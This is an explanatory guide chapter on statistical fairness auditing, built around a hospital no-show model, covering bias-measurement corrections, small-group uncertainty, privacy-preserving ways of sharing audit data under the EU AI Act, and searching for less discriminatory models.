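Auditors often summarize differences among many groups as one figure, the gap between the best-served group and the worst-served. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this figure is too high on average, because chance raises some groups' rates and lowers others'. One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, and the true accuracy is 80% in every group. By a standard approximation, measured accuracy would differ by about 28 points between the best and worst groups. With five groups of 1,000 people, the difference would be about 3 points. An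 auditor who compares 15 age bands and then 40 languages could therefore conclude that the model is less fair across languages, even if it is equally fair across both.

Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance of the groups' rates instead, because its bias is easy to remove. The auditor subtracts the average of the groups' squared standard errors. In the simulation, each squared standard error is 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50 = 0.0032. The measured variance also averages 0.0032, so the corrected figure averages about zero.

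Putting an interval around this figure takes a second correction. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly draws new samples from the records, with replacement, and recalculates the figure each time. Each redraw adds sampling noise to records that already contain some, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much. In simulations with no disparity between groups, 95% intervals without the second correction never contained the true value, while intervals with it did so more than 99% of the time. On census income data, intervals without the second correction indicated a clear disparity by race and by age in the share of high earners correctly identified, while the corrected intervals included zero. The corrected intervals leave open whether that share differed across those groups.

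In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) give guarantees that cover every group together, including overlapping ones such as women, people under 25 and women under 25. They also use the bootstrap, and in each redraw they find the group whose rate moved furthest from its original value, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets a margin wide enough for all the groups at once.

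An auditor can apply different standards to clearing a group and to flagging one. When clearing groups, the auditor limits the chance of wrongly clearing even one. When flagging them, the auditor limits the expected share of flags that are false, for instance to 10%, because a false flag usually does less harm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets this second limit. The auditor calculates each group's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the group's disparity were only just within the tolerance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 groups and a 10% limit, the auditor compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on in steps of 0.5%, then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is below its cut-off.

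In the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, the method flagged nearly every subgroup under 25 as having a false positive rate more than 5 points above the average. Among Black defendants, it traced the disparity to the younger ones. Comparing only Black and white defendants would have missed the pattern by age.

The guarantees hold only for large samples. In one simulation with 400 records, 17% of runs issued a false certificate, above the guaranteed 10%. The rate fell to 9.5% with 1,600 records. The 2026 certificate paper replaces the bootstrap with a method that reweights the existing records. It reports intervals with accuracy closer to the stated level and much shorter computing times, which helps when an audit covers thousands of groups. Its certificates have the flaw described above, but its intervals do not depend on the certificates.

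### Borrowing strength from other groups

Even a large sample can include very few people with a particular combination of characteristics. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the sample by race, age and sex gave 32 subgroups, 8 of which had fewer than 10 patients.

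An auditor can improve the estimate for a small group by using what is known about similar groups. The simplest way is to move each group's rate towards the average, and to move it further when the group is small. Suppose the model missed 15 of the 20 no-shows (75%) in a subgroup of group B, and 55% of the no-shows in group B overall. If subgroups' true rates typically differ from 55% by about 5 points, the subgroup's own rate gets a weight of only 17%, and the improved estimate is 58%.

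Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that predicts each subgroup's rate from its race, age and sex, and from facts such as the number of recent hospital stays. The regression also includes a separate term for each subgroup, so that the estimate for a subgroup with many records can stay close to the rate in those records. Their estimates were much more accurate than calculating each subgroup's rate separately, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Their intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Another regression method gave even narrower intervals, but these missed the true rate too often.

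Even with the method, the intervals for miss rates stayed so wide that Herlihy and colleagues called the sample too small for a conclusion. They warned against treating the result as evidence of equal performance.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Bayesian estimates, which borrow in a similar way, cannot replace a confidence interval in a statistical or ethical judgement, though it accepts that they may be more accurate. In the example, if the model really does miss 75% of that subgroup's no-shows, the borrowed estimate of 58% hides the harm. Borrowed estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but an auditor should publish the subgroup's own count, 15 of 20, next to them.

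### When the records are too few

Some groups are too small for a test to detect even the largest possible disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable result, a group needs at least 35 members before a test can detect that it is disadvantaged, even if all of them get that result, because 35 people would all get it by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). The hospital's clerk phones 16% of patients, so by the same arithmetic a subgroup of fewer than 22 patients could get no calls without the difference being statistically significant. For small groups, the paper replaces the usual interval with a Bayesian one, which remains usable but is very wide.

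A minimum group size does not guarantee a precise error rate. *Same Model, Different People* calculates error rates only for groups with at least 30 people who had the outcome and 30 who did not. That minimum is sensible, but with only 30 no-shows, a group's miss rate is still uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

The best response is to oversample, which means collecting more records from the group that has too few. If the hospital added 6,000 group B appointments and the miss rates stayed the same, the 95% interval for the gap would narrow to 10.8–19.2 points, clearly above the tolerance. Oversampling a group doesn't distort its own rates, but any figure for all patients then needs reweighting. The vendor trained the model on records from before April 2026, so the hospital can't use those and may have to wait for new appointments.

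The auditor can pool records across months, sites or several small groups. Pooling groups is risky because it can hide the one with the worst results. If the subgroup with 15 misses out of 20 were combined with another that had 81 out of 180, the combined miss rate would be 48%, which is lower than group B's overall rate.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing each group's size, raw disparity and uncertainty interval, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected. For the hospital's 10,000 records, that gap is about 8.5 points at 80% power.

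In the same paper's tests, its method certified a real 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an uncertified group as unresolved and examining evidence about the procedure, such as which features the model uses and how they relate to group membership. For the women over 80, the auditor could check whether the model relies on a field that is usually blank for them, such as a mobile phone number. This check doesn't require a minimum number of no-shows.

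## Sending audit data to an outside tool or auditor

The hospital can use a free web tool or hire an auditor to do the calculations, but either way it will usually have to provide its file of patient records first. That file shows which patients belong to a minority and which missed a hospital appointment.

### What happens to an uploaded file

The Aequitas web app takes a CSV file, a plain-text table with the columns described earlier. According to Aequitas' *Running the webapp locally*, the user uploads the file, then chooses the characteristics to compare, a reference group, the measures and the tolerance. The app takes its list of characteristics from the file's columns. The upload sends the whole file to the server, including any column that somebody forgot to delete, such as postcodes.

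That page has no information on where the hosted version stores files or when it deletes them, but it does show that Aequitas is a Python program that runs on a server and sends its results to a browser. Anyone who uses the online version therefore sends the whole file to somebody else's computer. The same program also runs on the user's own machine, with the same screens, and the file stays there. After installing the package, the user types `python -m serve` and opens 127.0.0.1:5000, the address a computer uses for itself. A user who prefers the hosted version should look for a storage notice beside the upload button and write to the operators if there isn't one.

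*FairnessLab* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer tool that also starts with an upload. The user answers six questions, including how much each decision helps or harms a person and whether the aim is equality or the best result for the worst-off group, and the tool builds a fairness measure from the answers. The paper does not cover storage either, but the demonstration is on GitHub Pages, which serves fixed files and does not run programs on visitors' data. The calculations therefore presumably happen in the visitor's browser. A script on the page could still send the data elsewhere, so a cautious user can load the page and disconnect from the internet before opening the file.

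### What the file gives away

Deleting the names does not make the file anonymous. Suppose the hospital removes names and patient numbers but keeps age in years, sex, site and appointment date. With 80 ages, 2 sexes, 4 sites and the 123 days from May to August, there are 78,720 possible combinations for 10,000 patients. If every combination were equally likely, about 88% of patients would be the only person with theirs. The real share would be lower, because patients cluster at certain ages and sites. But someone who knows that a 47-year-old female colleague had an appointment at the main site on 3 June could probably still find her row and learn her ethnic group and whether she turned up.

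Each copy of the file could also be stolen. If a vendor keeps uploads for a year after a one-day audit, the records are at risk for the whole year on a computer whose security the hospital cannot check. The vendor might also reuse the records, since a company that audits models may sell them too, and 10,000 appointments with known outcomes are useful for training its own no-show predictor.

The file can also expose the hospital's model. A recipient who has the patients' details together with their scores can train an imitation of the model, and the hospital's contract with its supplier may forbid this. A file with only the group, the flag and the outcome is of very little use for imitating the model, but the model's error rates can still be calculated from it, and a rival supplier might quote them.

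### What the results give away

Publishing only the rates can still reveal facts about individual patients. Suppose a report gives the miss rate for group B women over 80 at one clinic as 3 of 7. A patient then has her record deleted, and the corrected report gives 2 of 6. Anyone who knows that hers was the only record removed can work out two facts about her. The denominator, which counts no-shows, fell by one, so she missed her appointment. The numerator, which counts no-shows that the model failed to flag, also fell by one, so the model failed to flag her. A new figure of 3 of 6 would have meant that she was a no-show whom the model did flag, and an unchanged 3 of 7 would have meant that she came.

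Publishing percentages instead of counts doesn't protect individual records. In a subgroup with fewer than 14 no-shows, 42.9% can only be 3 of 7. If the figure becomes 33.3% when one record is removed, it can only be 2 of 6, so the removed record was one of the 3. A large group gives little more protection, since removing one such record would change group B's 220 of 400 to 219 of 399.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, uses a similar example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 for public consultation. As the law firm Freshfields retells it, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. Internal reports show that five of them earn €480,000 combined, so the sixth earns €70,000. The draft covers totals as well as individual records.

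Hamman, Chen and Dutta showed in 2023 that a developer can do this kind of subtraction on purpose. In their setting, developers aren't allowed to see anyone's protected characteristics, but a compliance team that has them calculates the gap between groups for any model the developers submit. A developer can learn one person's group from a single well-chosen submission.

In the hospital, a developer could learn patient 17's group by submitting a "model" that flags only that patient. The gap in flag rates would be 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points, if the patient is in group A, and 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 points, if the patient is in group B. If the compliance team refused to test a model that flags so few people, the developer could submit the ordinary model, which flags 1,600 patients, then a version that also flags patient 17, and compare the two gaps.

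Repeating this for everyone would take about 10,000 queries. Hamman and colleagues cut the number with compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a list that is mostly zeros from a few measurements. When the smallest group has N people out of n, and N is much smaller than n, the number of queries grows in proportion to N × log(n ÷ N). For a group of 50 among 10,000 people, that expression is about 265, and the number of queries is a constant multiple of it. To make this recovery harder, they add random noise to each answer, scaled to how much one person could change the gap in data like those at hand. In their tests on census and artificial data, this worked better than a standard method that scales the noise to the worst case.

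### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

In the EU, sending the file may also be illegal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so the hospital's group column would not need an exemption if it contained only age bands, but the appointment records may themselves count as health data.

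Article 4a of the AI Act, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, makes an exception for bias audits. It replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the exception to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. According to its recitals, it did so because bias can also come from a deployer's actions or from tools outside the high-risk list, such as risk scores for public permit applications. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

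All six conditions apply to everyone who uses the exception:

| Condition | Requirement | In the hospital's audit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The hospital tries such data first, or records why they would fail |
| (b) | Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Random codes replace patient numbers, and the audit file stays apart from the booking system |
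| (c) | Strict, documented controls, so that only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access | One named analyst opens the file, and the system logs it |
| (d) | No transmission to other parties, and no other access by them | The file stays in the hospital |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The plan sets a deletion date |
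| (f) | Records of why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do | The analyst files the reasons with the audit plan |

The data protection authorities influenced the wording. The European Commission's draft had required only that the processing be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the newly covered organisations. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the wider exception in principle but asked for "strictly necessary" throughout. The final text uses that wording. They also wanted the exception for lower-risk systems limited to sufficiently serious cases, with examples in a recital. The final text limits it to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and the recital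 gives public permits as an example.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, it argues that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also warns that regulators will struggle to detect misuse in systems that are not high-risk, because most of the Act's requirements do not apply to them. EDRi considers pseudonymisation too weak for detailed records and cites research in which AI tools re-identified people in pseudonymised data. The calculation above supports this point, because replacing patient numbers with codes does not hide a patient whose combination of age, sex, site and date is unique.

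Condition (e) conflicts with the advice to repeat audits. If the hospital finds a gap in March and corrects it in April, it has to delete the group column, then ask patients for their group again for a repeat audit in September. It can keep the counts from the first audit if they are too coarse to identify anyone.

### Whether a hired auditor is an "other party"

Condition (d) is the difficult one for a hospital that wants to hire an auditor. The GDPR lets an organisation pass personal data to a processor, a contractor that handles the data only on the organisation's instructions, and its definition of a "third party" excludes processors. If "other parties" in the AI Act means the same, the hospital could send the file to an auditor under a processing contract. Condition (c) gives this reading some support, because "authorised persons" bound by confidentiality could include a contractor's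 staff. If "other parties" did include processors, a hospital might, oddly, be barred from keeping the audit file with the cloud company that already stores its patient records.

The article uses the phrase "other parties" rather than the GDPR's "third parties", and it makes no exception for processors. It also covers data "otherwise accessed", so an auditor who logs in to the hospital's computer remotely could breach it without transferring any files. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) discusses a European software group that shares sensitive data with overseas specialists in unbiased AI. It concludes that this breaks the condition, which was then in Article 10(5), even though the GDPR allows data sharing through controllers and processors.

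The authorities have not settled the point. Neither the joint opinion nor EDRi's paper discusses processors, though EDRi's objection to sensitive data entering the AI supply chain fits a strict reading better. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. According to *A view from Brussels*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an EDPB legal officer said the guidelines would cover bias detection, and the final version could come by the end of 2026.

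Until then, the hospital should assume that an auditor is an "other party". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital of the AI Act that suggests avoiding this problem with technology that brings algorithms to the data, so that nobody transmits or copies the raw records. The recital mentions training AI systems, but an audit can work the same way.

### Keeping the records in the hospital

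For its main audit, the hospital may not need to send any records. The group, the flag and the outcome each have two possible values, so the 10,000-row file contains no more information than the eight counts in the two confusion tables. The hospital can email those counts, and the auditor can calculate every rate, ratio and confidence interval from them. Splitting each group by sex doubles the number of counts to 16. If a tool accepts only files, the hospital can generate one from the counts, with no patient codes and the rows in random order.

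An auditor who doesn't receive the rows can't check them or try a grouping that nobody planned. Outsiders have the same problem when a hospital runs Aequitas locally, because they have to trust the hospital's own figures for the model it bought. The local version is as accurate as the hosted one, and the hospital has to trust only the package it installs.

An auditor who wants more control can write a script, test it on invented rows with the right column names, and have the hospital run it on the real file and return the totals. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran reporters' tests on its own data. The results are exact. The main burden is staff time, because a script usually fails the first time it runs on data from a real booking system. The hospital should read the script before running it to make sure it prints only totals.

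The auditor has to trust the hospital to run the script on the right rows, because the hospital could delete unfavorable ones first to get a better result. To make this harder, they can agree in the plan on which rows to exclude. Before it sees the script, the hospital can also send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a row. This doesn't prove that the file was complete and accurate when the hash was made.

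*Fairness versus privacy* describes another option, in which a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, holds the sensitive data, runs the analysis on its own premises and shares only the results. This suits a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity if the country's statistics office has. The ethnicity data would never leave the office, but the hospital would have to send its flags and outcomes in enough detail to match them to people. If those records count as health data, condition (d) is a problem again.

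If rows do have to leave the hospital, it should remove detail from them first. Replacing exact ages with four age bands and dropping the appointment date leaves 32 combinations of age, sex and site, with an average of about 310 patients in each. The audit then can't examine narrower age ranges, so it might miss a problem like the one among HIV patients aged 18 to 25.

A common protection in published tables is to leave out any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people. The hospital also has to leave out a second figure if readers could use it to work out the first. For example, they could find the number of women in group B by subtracting the number of men from the group's total. These omissions remove the small subgroups whose raw counts an auditor should otherwise publish. One compromise is to give those counts to the hospital's decision-maker and publish figures only for the larger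 groups.

Leaving out small figures does not prevent someone from comparing 220 of 400 with 219 of 399 to work out one person's result. Rounding to whole percentages helps, since both become 55%, and it changes each figure by at most half a percentage point. It does not guarantee privacy, though, because one person can sometimes change the rounded percentage.

### Adding noise to the figures

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the results of an analysis. Removing the record can change the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. The factor is about 2.7 when epsilon is 1 and about 1.1 when it is 0.1, so a smaller epsilon protects people better.

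For a table of counts, the usual method adds a random number to each count, typically about 1.4 ÷ ε in size. With ε = 1, the 3 of 7 might become 4.1 of 7.6 and the later 2 of 6 might become 2.9 of 5.5, and a reader could not tell whether the missing patient had kept her appointment. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy for the hospital, as standard errors in percentage points.

| Miss rate | Error from sampling | Added by noise, ε = 1 | Added by noise, ε = 0.1 |
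|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 320 of 800 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Group B, 220 of 400 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Subgroup, 3 of 7 | 19 | 14 | Too large to use |

Differential privacy noise at an epsilon of 1 barely changes the estimates for the two main groups. It makes the subgroup's already poor estimate worse, but seven no-shows were too few to support a conclusion even without the noise.

The guarantee weakens with every release, because the epsilons add up. Two reports with an epsilon of 1 each give the protection of a single report with an epsilon of 2, and someone who requested the same table a hundred times could average the noise away. The hospital has to limit the total epsilon and stop releasing reports when it reaches that limit. Patients have to trust whoever adds the noise, since that person sees the true counts.

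*Eyes Off My Data*, a 2023 report by the non-profit Partnership on AI, examines "differentially private federated statistics", a design that relies less on such a person. Individual records stay on people's own devices, which send protected contributions, and the organisation sees only noisy totals. People still have to trust the software on their devices. The noise also doesn't stop an organisation from using a true finding against a whole group.

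### Releasing altered or synthetic records

An auditor who wants to explore the data needs more than totals. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single release of protected rows. The auditor names the group of interest and the number of rows. The company runs its model on its own records, then either scrambles the results or trains a generator to produce synthetic rows with the same patterns. The auditor calculates the rates from the released rows. Because there is only one release, nobody can submit a second query and subtract one result from the other.

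Their argument for using the company's own records is that an auditor who sends test profiles to a model has to guess who its customers are. They trained an income model on Californians and measured the gap in flag rates between men and women. The true gap was 0.01, but measuring it with people from other states gave an answer that was wrong by about 0.13 on average. With people from Nebraska, Utah or four other states, the auditor would have reached the wrong verdict under the paper's limit of 0.2. (The paper derives that limit from the 80% rule, but the hospital's flag rates fail that rule with a gap of only 0.05.)

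Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the error can be as large as the difference between the two populations. For example, a model might treat men and women alike except among self-employed people, where it flags every man and no woman. If none of the company's customers are self-employed but 10% of the auditor's profiles are, the auditor will report a 10-point gap between men and women when the gap among customers is zero.

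The scrambling method keeps each entry with a probability of e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1), where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with another value. (The paper calls this the probability of flipping an entry, but the formula gives the probability of keeping it.) With an epsilon of 1, a yes-or-no entry stays the same 73% of the time. If the hospital scrambled only its flags, the flag rates of 15% and 20% would appear as 33.8% and 36.1%. The auditor can use the 73% to estimate the true rates, but the standard error of group B's rate rises from 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points, about what the hospital would get with 300 patients instead of 2,000. Scrambling the outcomes and groups as well would increase the error further.

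The generators, called MST and AIM, measure selected tables with noise and then create rows to match. One of those tables counts people by group, outcome and prediction, which for the hospital gives the same eight counts. For the planned measures, the hospital could therefore publish the eight counts with noise and skip the synthetic file, which uses part of its privacy budget on 12 other tables. The synthetic file is more useful for questions nobody planned, but only if they concern patterns the generator measured.

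In tests on two sets of US census records, all three versions came close to the true gap with a modest number of rows. The test-profile audit converged to a wrong value no matter how many profiles it used. Smaller epsilons made the estimates less accurate. On the larger dataset, the synthetic versions were unstable at middle settings, while scrambling converged more slowly but more predictably.

These results are for an epsilon of 10, which is very weak protection. One person's record could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that textbook values run from 0.01 to about 1.1, though Apple reports using 4 or 8. The comparison auditor in the tests was also easy to beat, because it drew every characteristic at random from its possible values, so 90-year-olds were as common as 40-year-olds. An auditor with a census table could do better,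 though the Californian test suggests this might not be enough.

The auditor also has to trust the company, which labels the rows itself and could do so with a fairer model than the one its customers face. The method matters for condition (a) of Article 4a, because if synthetic rows give the right answer, a hospital can hardly argue that its analyst had to work with the real ones. But somebody has to process the real group data to make the synthetic rows, so the hospital still needs the exception for that step.

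### Encryption and proofs

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Kilbertus and colleagues applied it to fairness in 2018, so that a company and a regulator could check a model without either learning anyone's sensitive characteristics.

A simple version would work for the hospital. Each patient's number is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The patient's browser splits that number into two parts that add up to it once any millions are dropped. A group B patient might send 372,516 to the hospital and 627,485 to the auditor, which add up to 1,000,001, or 1 without the million. Either part alone is a random number. The hospital then tells the auditor which row codes belong to the 660 no-shows the model flagged, and the hospital and auditor each add up their own parts for those rows. Their two sums, again without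 the millions, add up to 180, the number of flagged no-shows from group B. The same steps for all 1,200 no-shows give 400, so the model flagged 45% of group B's no-shows.

The answer is exact, and each side only has to add up 1,860 numbers. The effort goes into building the form and persuading patients to fill it in. More complicated tasks, such as training a model on hidden data, require the parties to multiply hidden numbers, which takes far more communication. Patients have to trust that the hospital and the auditor will not combine their parts. Repeated audits also still need noise, because someone could subtract one published result from another to learn about individual patients.

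A supplier that will not show its model to anyone can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove its error rates. It first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one particular model. It then produces a proof that this model gives the stated rates on a given set of records, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. The rates are exact, but producing the proof takes much more computing than running the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues' *Confidential-PROFITT* (2022) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a developer trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint. A proof of error rates cannot show that the records describe real people. It also cannot show that the supplier uses the same model on its customers, unless the supplier issues a proof with each decision.

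### Which arrangement suits which data

Most audits need only the arrangements in the first three rows of the table. Arrangements can be combined, for example by adding noise to the totals from an auditor's script.

| Data and purpose | Arrangement | What leaves the organisation | What someone still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or already public records | Hosted web tool | The whole file | The tool's arithmetic |
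| A few planned groups, each with many people | Local run, or counts by email | 8 to 16 counts | The owner's counts |
| Ethnicity, religion or health data, especially in the EU | Owner runs the auditor's script | Totals | That the owner used the right rows |
| Groups recorded only by a statistics office | The office runs the analysis | Flags, outcomes and matching details | The office, and the matching |
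| Published figures for small subgroups, or repeated reports | Differential privacy with a fixed total budget | Noisy counts | Whoever adds the noise |
| An auditor who needs to explore unplanned questions | One release of scrambled or synthetic rows | Protected rows | The owner's labelling, and a low enough epsilon |
| People who will not tell the owner their group | Secure multi-party computation | Row codes and sums of random-looking numbers | That the parties do not pool their parts |
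| A supplier that will not show its model | Zero-knowledge proof | The rates and a proof | That the records are real |

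## Choosing between models and revising one after a finding

The hospital's first model failed its plan, so the hospital asks the vendor what other models it has built. The vendor sends three, and the hospital tests all four on the same 10,000 appointments, with 1,600 calls for each model.

| Candidate | No-shows found | Share caught: A, B | Gap in points | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 60%, 45% | 15 | 0.75 |
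| 2 | 656 | 58%, 48% | 10 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 640 | 56%, 48% | 8 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 636 | 57%, 45% | 12 | 0.79 |

Candidate 2 finds 16 fewer no-shows than candidate 1 in group A and 12 more in group B. The miss rate rises from 40% to 42% in group A and falls from 55% to 52% in group B, so the gap narrows from 15 points to 10, which only just meets the hospital's tolerance. The hospital can drop candidate 4, because candidate 2 finds more no-shows and has a smaller gap. None of the other three beats another on both measures, so they form what engineers call the Pareto frontier.

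*Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added this comparison to the Aequitas toolkit. The software trains many candidates, plots each one's fairness against its performance, and highlights the one with the best trade-off. The best trade-off depends on how much weight the user gives each, so the hospital should fix a rule before it sees the plot. It might choose the candidate that finds the most no-shows among those within its tolerances, and reject any that finds over 2% fewer than the best candidate overall. The minimum is then 647 no-shows found, and only candidate 2 qualifies.

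The 12 extra no-shows that candidate 2 catches in group B could still be due to chance. Only patients on whom the two models disagree can show which is better. Suppose candidate 2 catches 40 of B's no-shows that candidate 1 missed, and misses 28 that candidate 1 caught. The standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 28), or 8, so 12 is only one and a half standard errors from zero. Choosing candidate 2 is still reasonable, since it catches only four fewer no-shows overall in 10,000 appointments, but the hospital can't yet say that it is fairer.

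### Why near-equal models differ, and how lenders search among them

Two equally accurate models can each find 660 no-shows but flag different patients, which researchers call model multiplicity. This happens because many patients score close to the threshold, and small changes in training, such as the random order in which the program reads the records, move some of them above it and others below.

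For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues retrained three common kinds of model thousands of times on samples of 3,000 census or mortgage records. The gap in flag rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. Hays and colleagues expect retraining to help less on industry data sets, which are much larger.

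American discrimination law gives companies a reason to look for such models. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff shows that a policy produces a disparity, and the defendant shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need. The defendant can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. This year's change to Regulation B removed the disparate-impact test from the credit rules, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, which advises them not to drop the analysis.

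*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the most systematic search method. It covers every linear model, meaning one that multiplies each characteristic by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. A solver looks for the weights that give the smallest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused, without refusing more good borrowers overall or approving more defaulters than the lender's present model does. Unlike trial and error, the solver can prove when no linear model would do better on the records used. In 14 of 18 tests it found an answer it could prove was the best, often within minutes. A different kind of model, or one with better data, might still do better.

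The method needs only the lender's overall error rates and a set of records showing outcomes and group membership, so a regulator could use it without seeing the model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) extends the search to several types of model, using mortgage lending as its example.

Researchers disagree about how much searching for a less discriminatory model is enough. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that one exists in nearly all cases, and that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that such a model cannot be defined by numbers alone, so the law has to rely on what is reasonable.

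Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop one part of the search, repeated retraining. After each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far, and multiplies it by the largest possible improvement. If the best gap is 10 points and the chance is at most 2%, one more model will narrow the gap by at most 0.2 points on average. The developer stops when that improvement is worth less than the cost of training another model. In their tests, the gain from another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, but each model cost a tiny fraction of a cent to train, so a developer with data of that size has little reason to stop at one.

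Lenders often do only a limited search for less discriminatory models. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most of those who described a search relied on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one characteristic at a time and retrains the model. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models, presumably because the remaining characteristics carry the same information. A few lenders train thousands of candidates and pick the least discriminatory within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss in performance, and one participant had heard developers object to a change in the sixth decimal place.

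Two participants pointed out that the same lenders let a live model's performance slip by more than that before they retrain it. A hospital can judge candidates by the loss it would accept in a live model. If it would let a live model find 3% fewer no-shows before asking the vendor for an update, it can hardly call candidate 3 unusable for finding 3% fewer than the best candidate.

### The reoffending list and the practice it replaced

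The current practice is also one of the options. In the reoffending project, the city had been choosing its 150 people by how often they had recently been in contact with the criminal justice system. According to Saleiro and colleagues, 43% of the people on such a list went on to reoffend, compared with 73% for the selected model and 4.4% for people picked at random. In a list of 150, that is about 65 people for the city's method and 110 for the model.

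The audit found higher false omission rates for Black people (5.6%) and Hispanic people (4.4%) than for white people (3.5%), and for people aged 18 to 25 (6%) than for those aged 36 to 55 (3%). The model passed the comparison between men and women. The city's method was more biased than the model on this measure and on the false discovery rate, which is more informative when there are so few places.

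The disparity looks different when measured by the share of reoffenders on the list. If the model's flags were right 73% of the time in both groups, the list included about 0.72% of the Black people who reoffended (0.055% × 0.73 ÷ 5.6%) and 0.58% of the white people who did. By this estimate, Black people who needed help were slightly more likely to be offered it, but only about 15 white people were on the list, so the difference could easily be chance. Going back to the city's own method would have correctly identified 45 fewer people and, by the published account, made the disparities worse. A more useful comparison would be with the several hundred other models the team built, to see whether one was nearly as precise and less unequal, but the paper does not make it.

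### Tracing a gap to its cause

If no candidate is good enough, the developers have to find out why. The hospital should check the outcome column first, because every other check relies on it.

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outcome variable | Compare the groups at the same score on a second measure of what matters | One group is worse off at the same score | Predict a different outcome |
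| Too few records | Retrain with half of group B's training records | B's miss rate rises, say from 55% to 60% | Collect more B records, or give them more weight |
| A feature that works differently by group | Compare no-show rates at the same score, then feature by feature | At scores of 0.1 to 0.2, 14% of A and 26% of B miss their appointments | Add or split the feature |
| The threshold | Look at patients just above and just below it | Scores mean the same in both groups, but more of B's no-shows are just below the line | Separate thresholds, or more calls |

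The second check works because a model that would still improve with more records will get worse when it loses some. If B's miss rate stays at 55% with half the records, the model has probably learned all it can about B from its current fields, and thousands more rows of the same kind won't help.

The third cause is common in records that depend on past contact. Suppose the model relies on the number of appointments a patient has missed. Many B patients registered recently and have no history, so the field shows zero and the model treats them as reliable. The vendor could add a field for how long each patient has been registered, so that the model can distinguish new patients from those with a good attendance record.

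### Obermeyer and the cost of care

In a 2019 *Science* paper, Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case of a poor outcome variable. Many American hospitals used a commercial score to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically enrolled patients whose scores were in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

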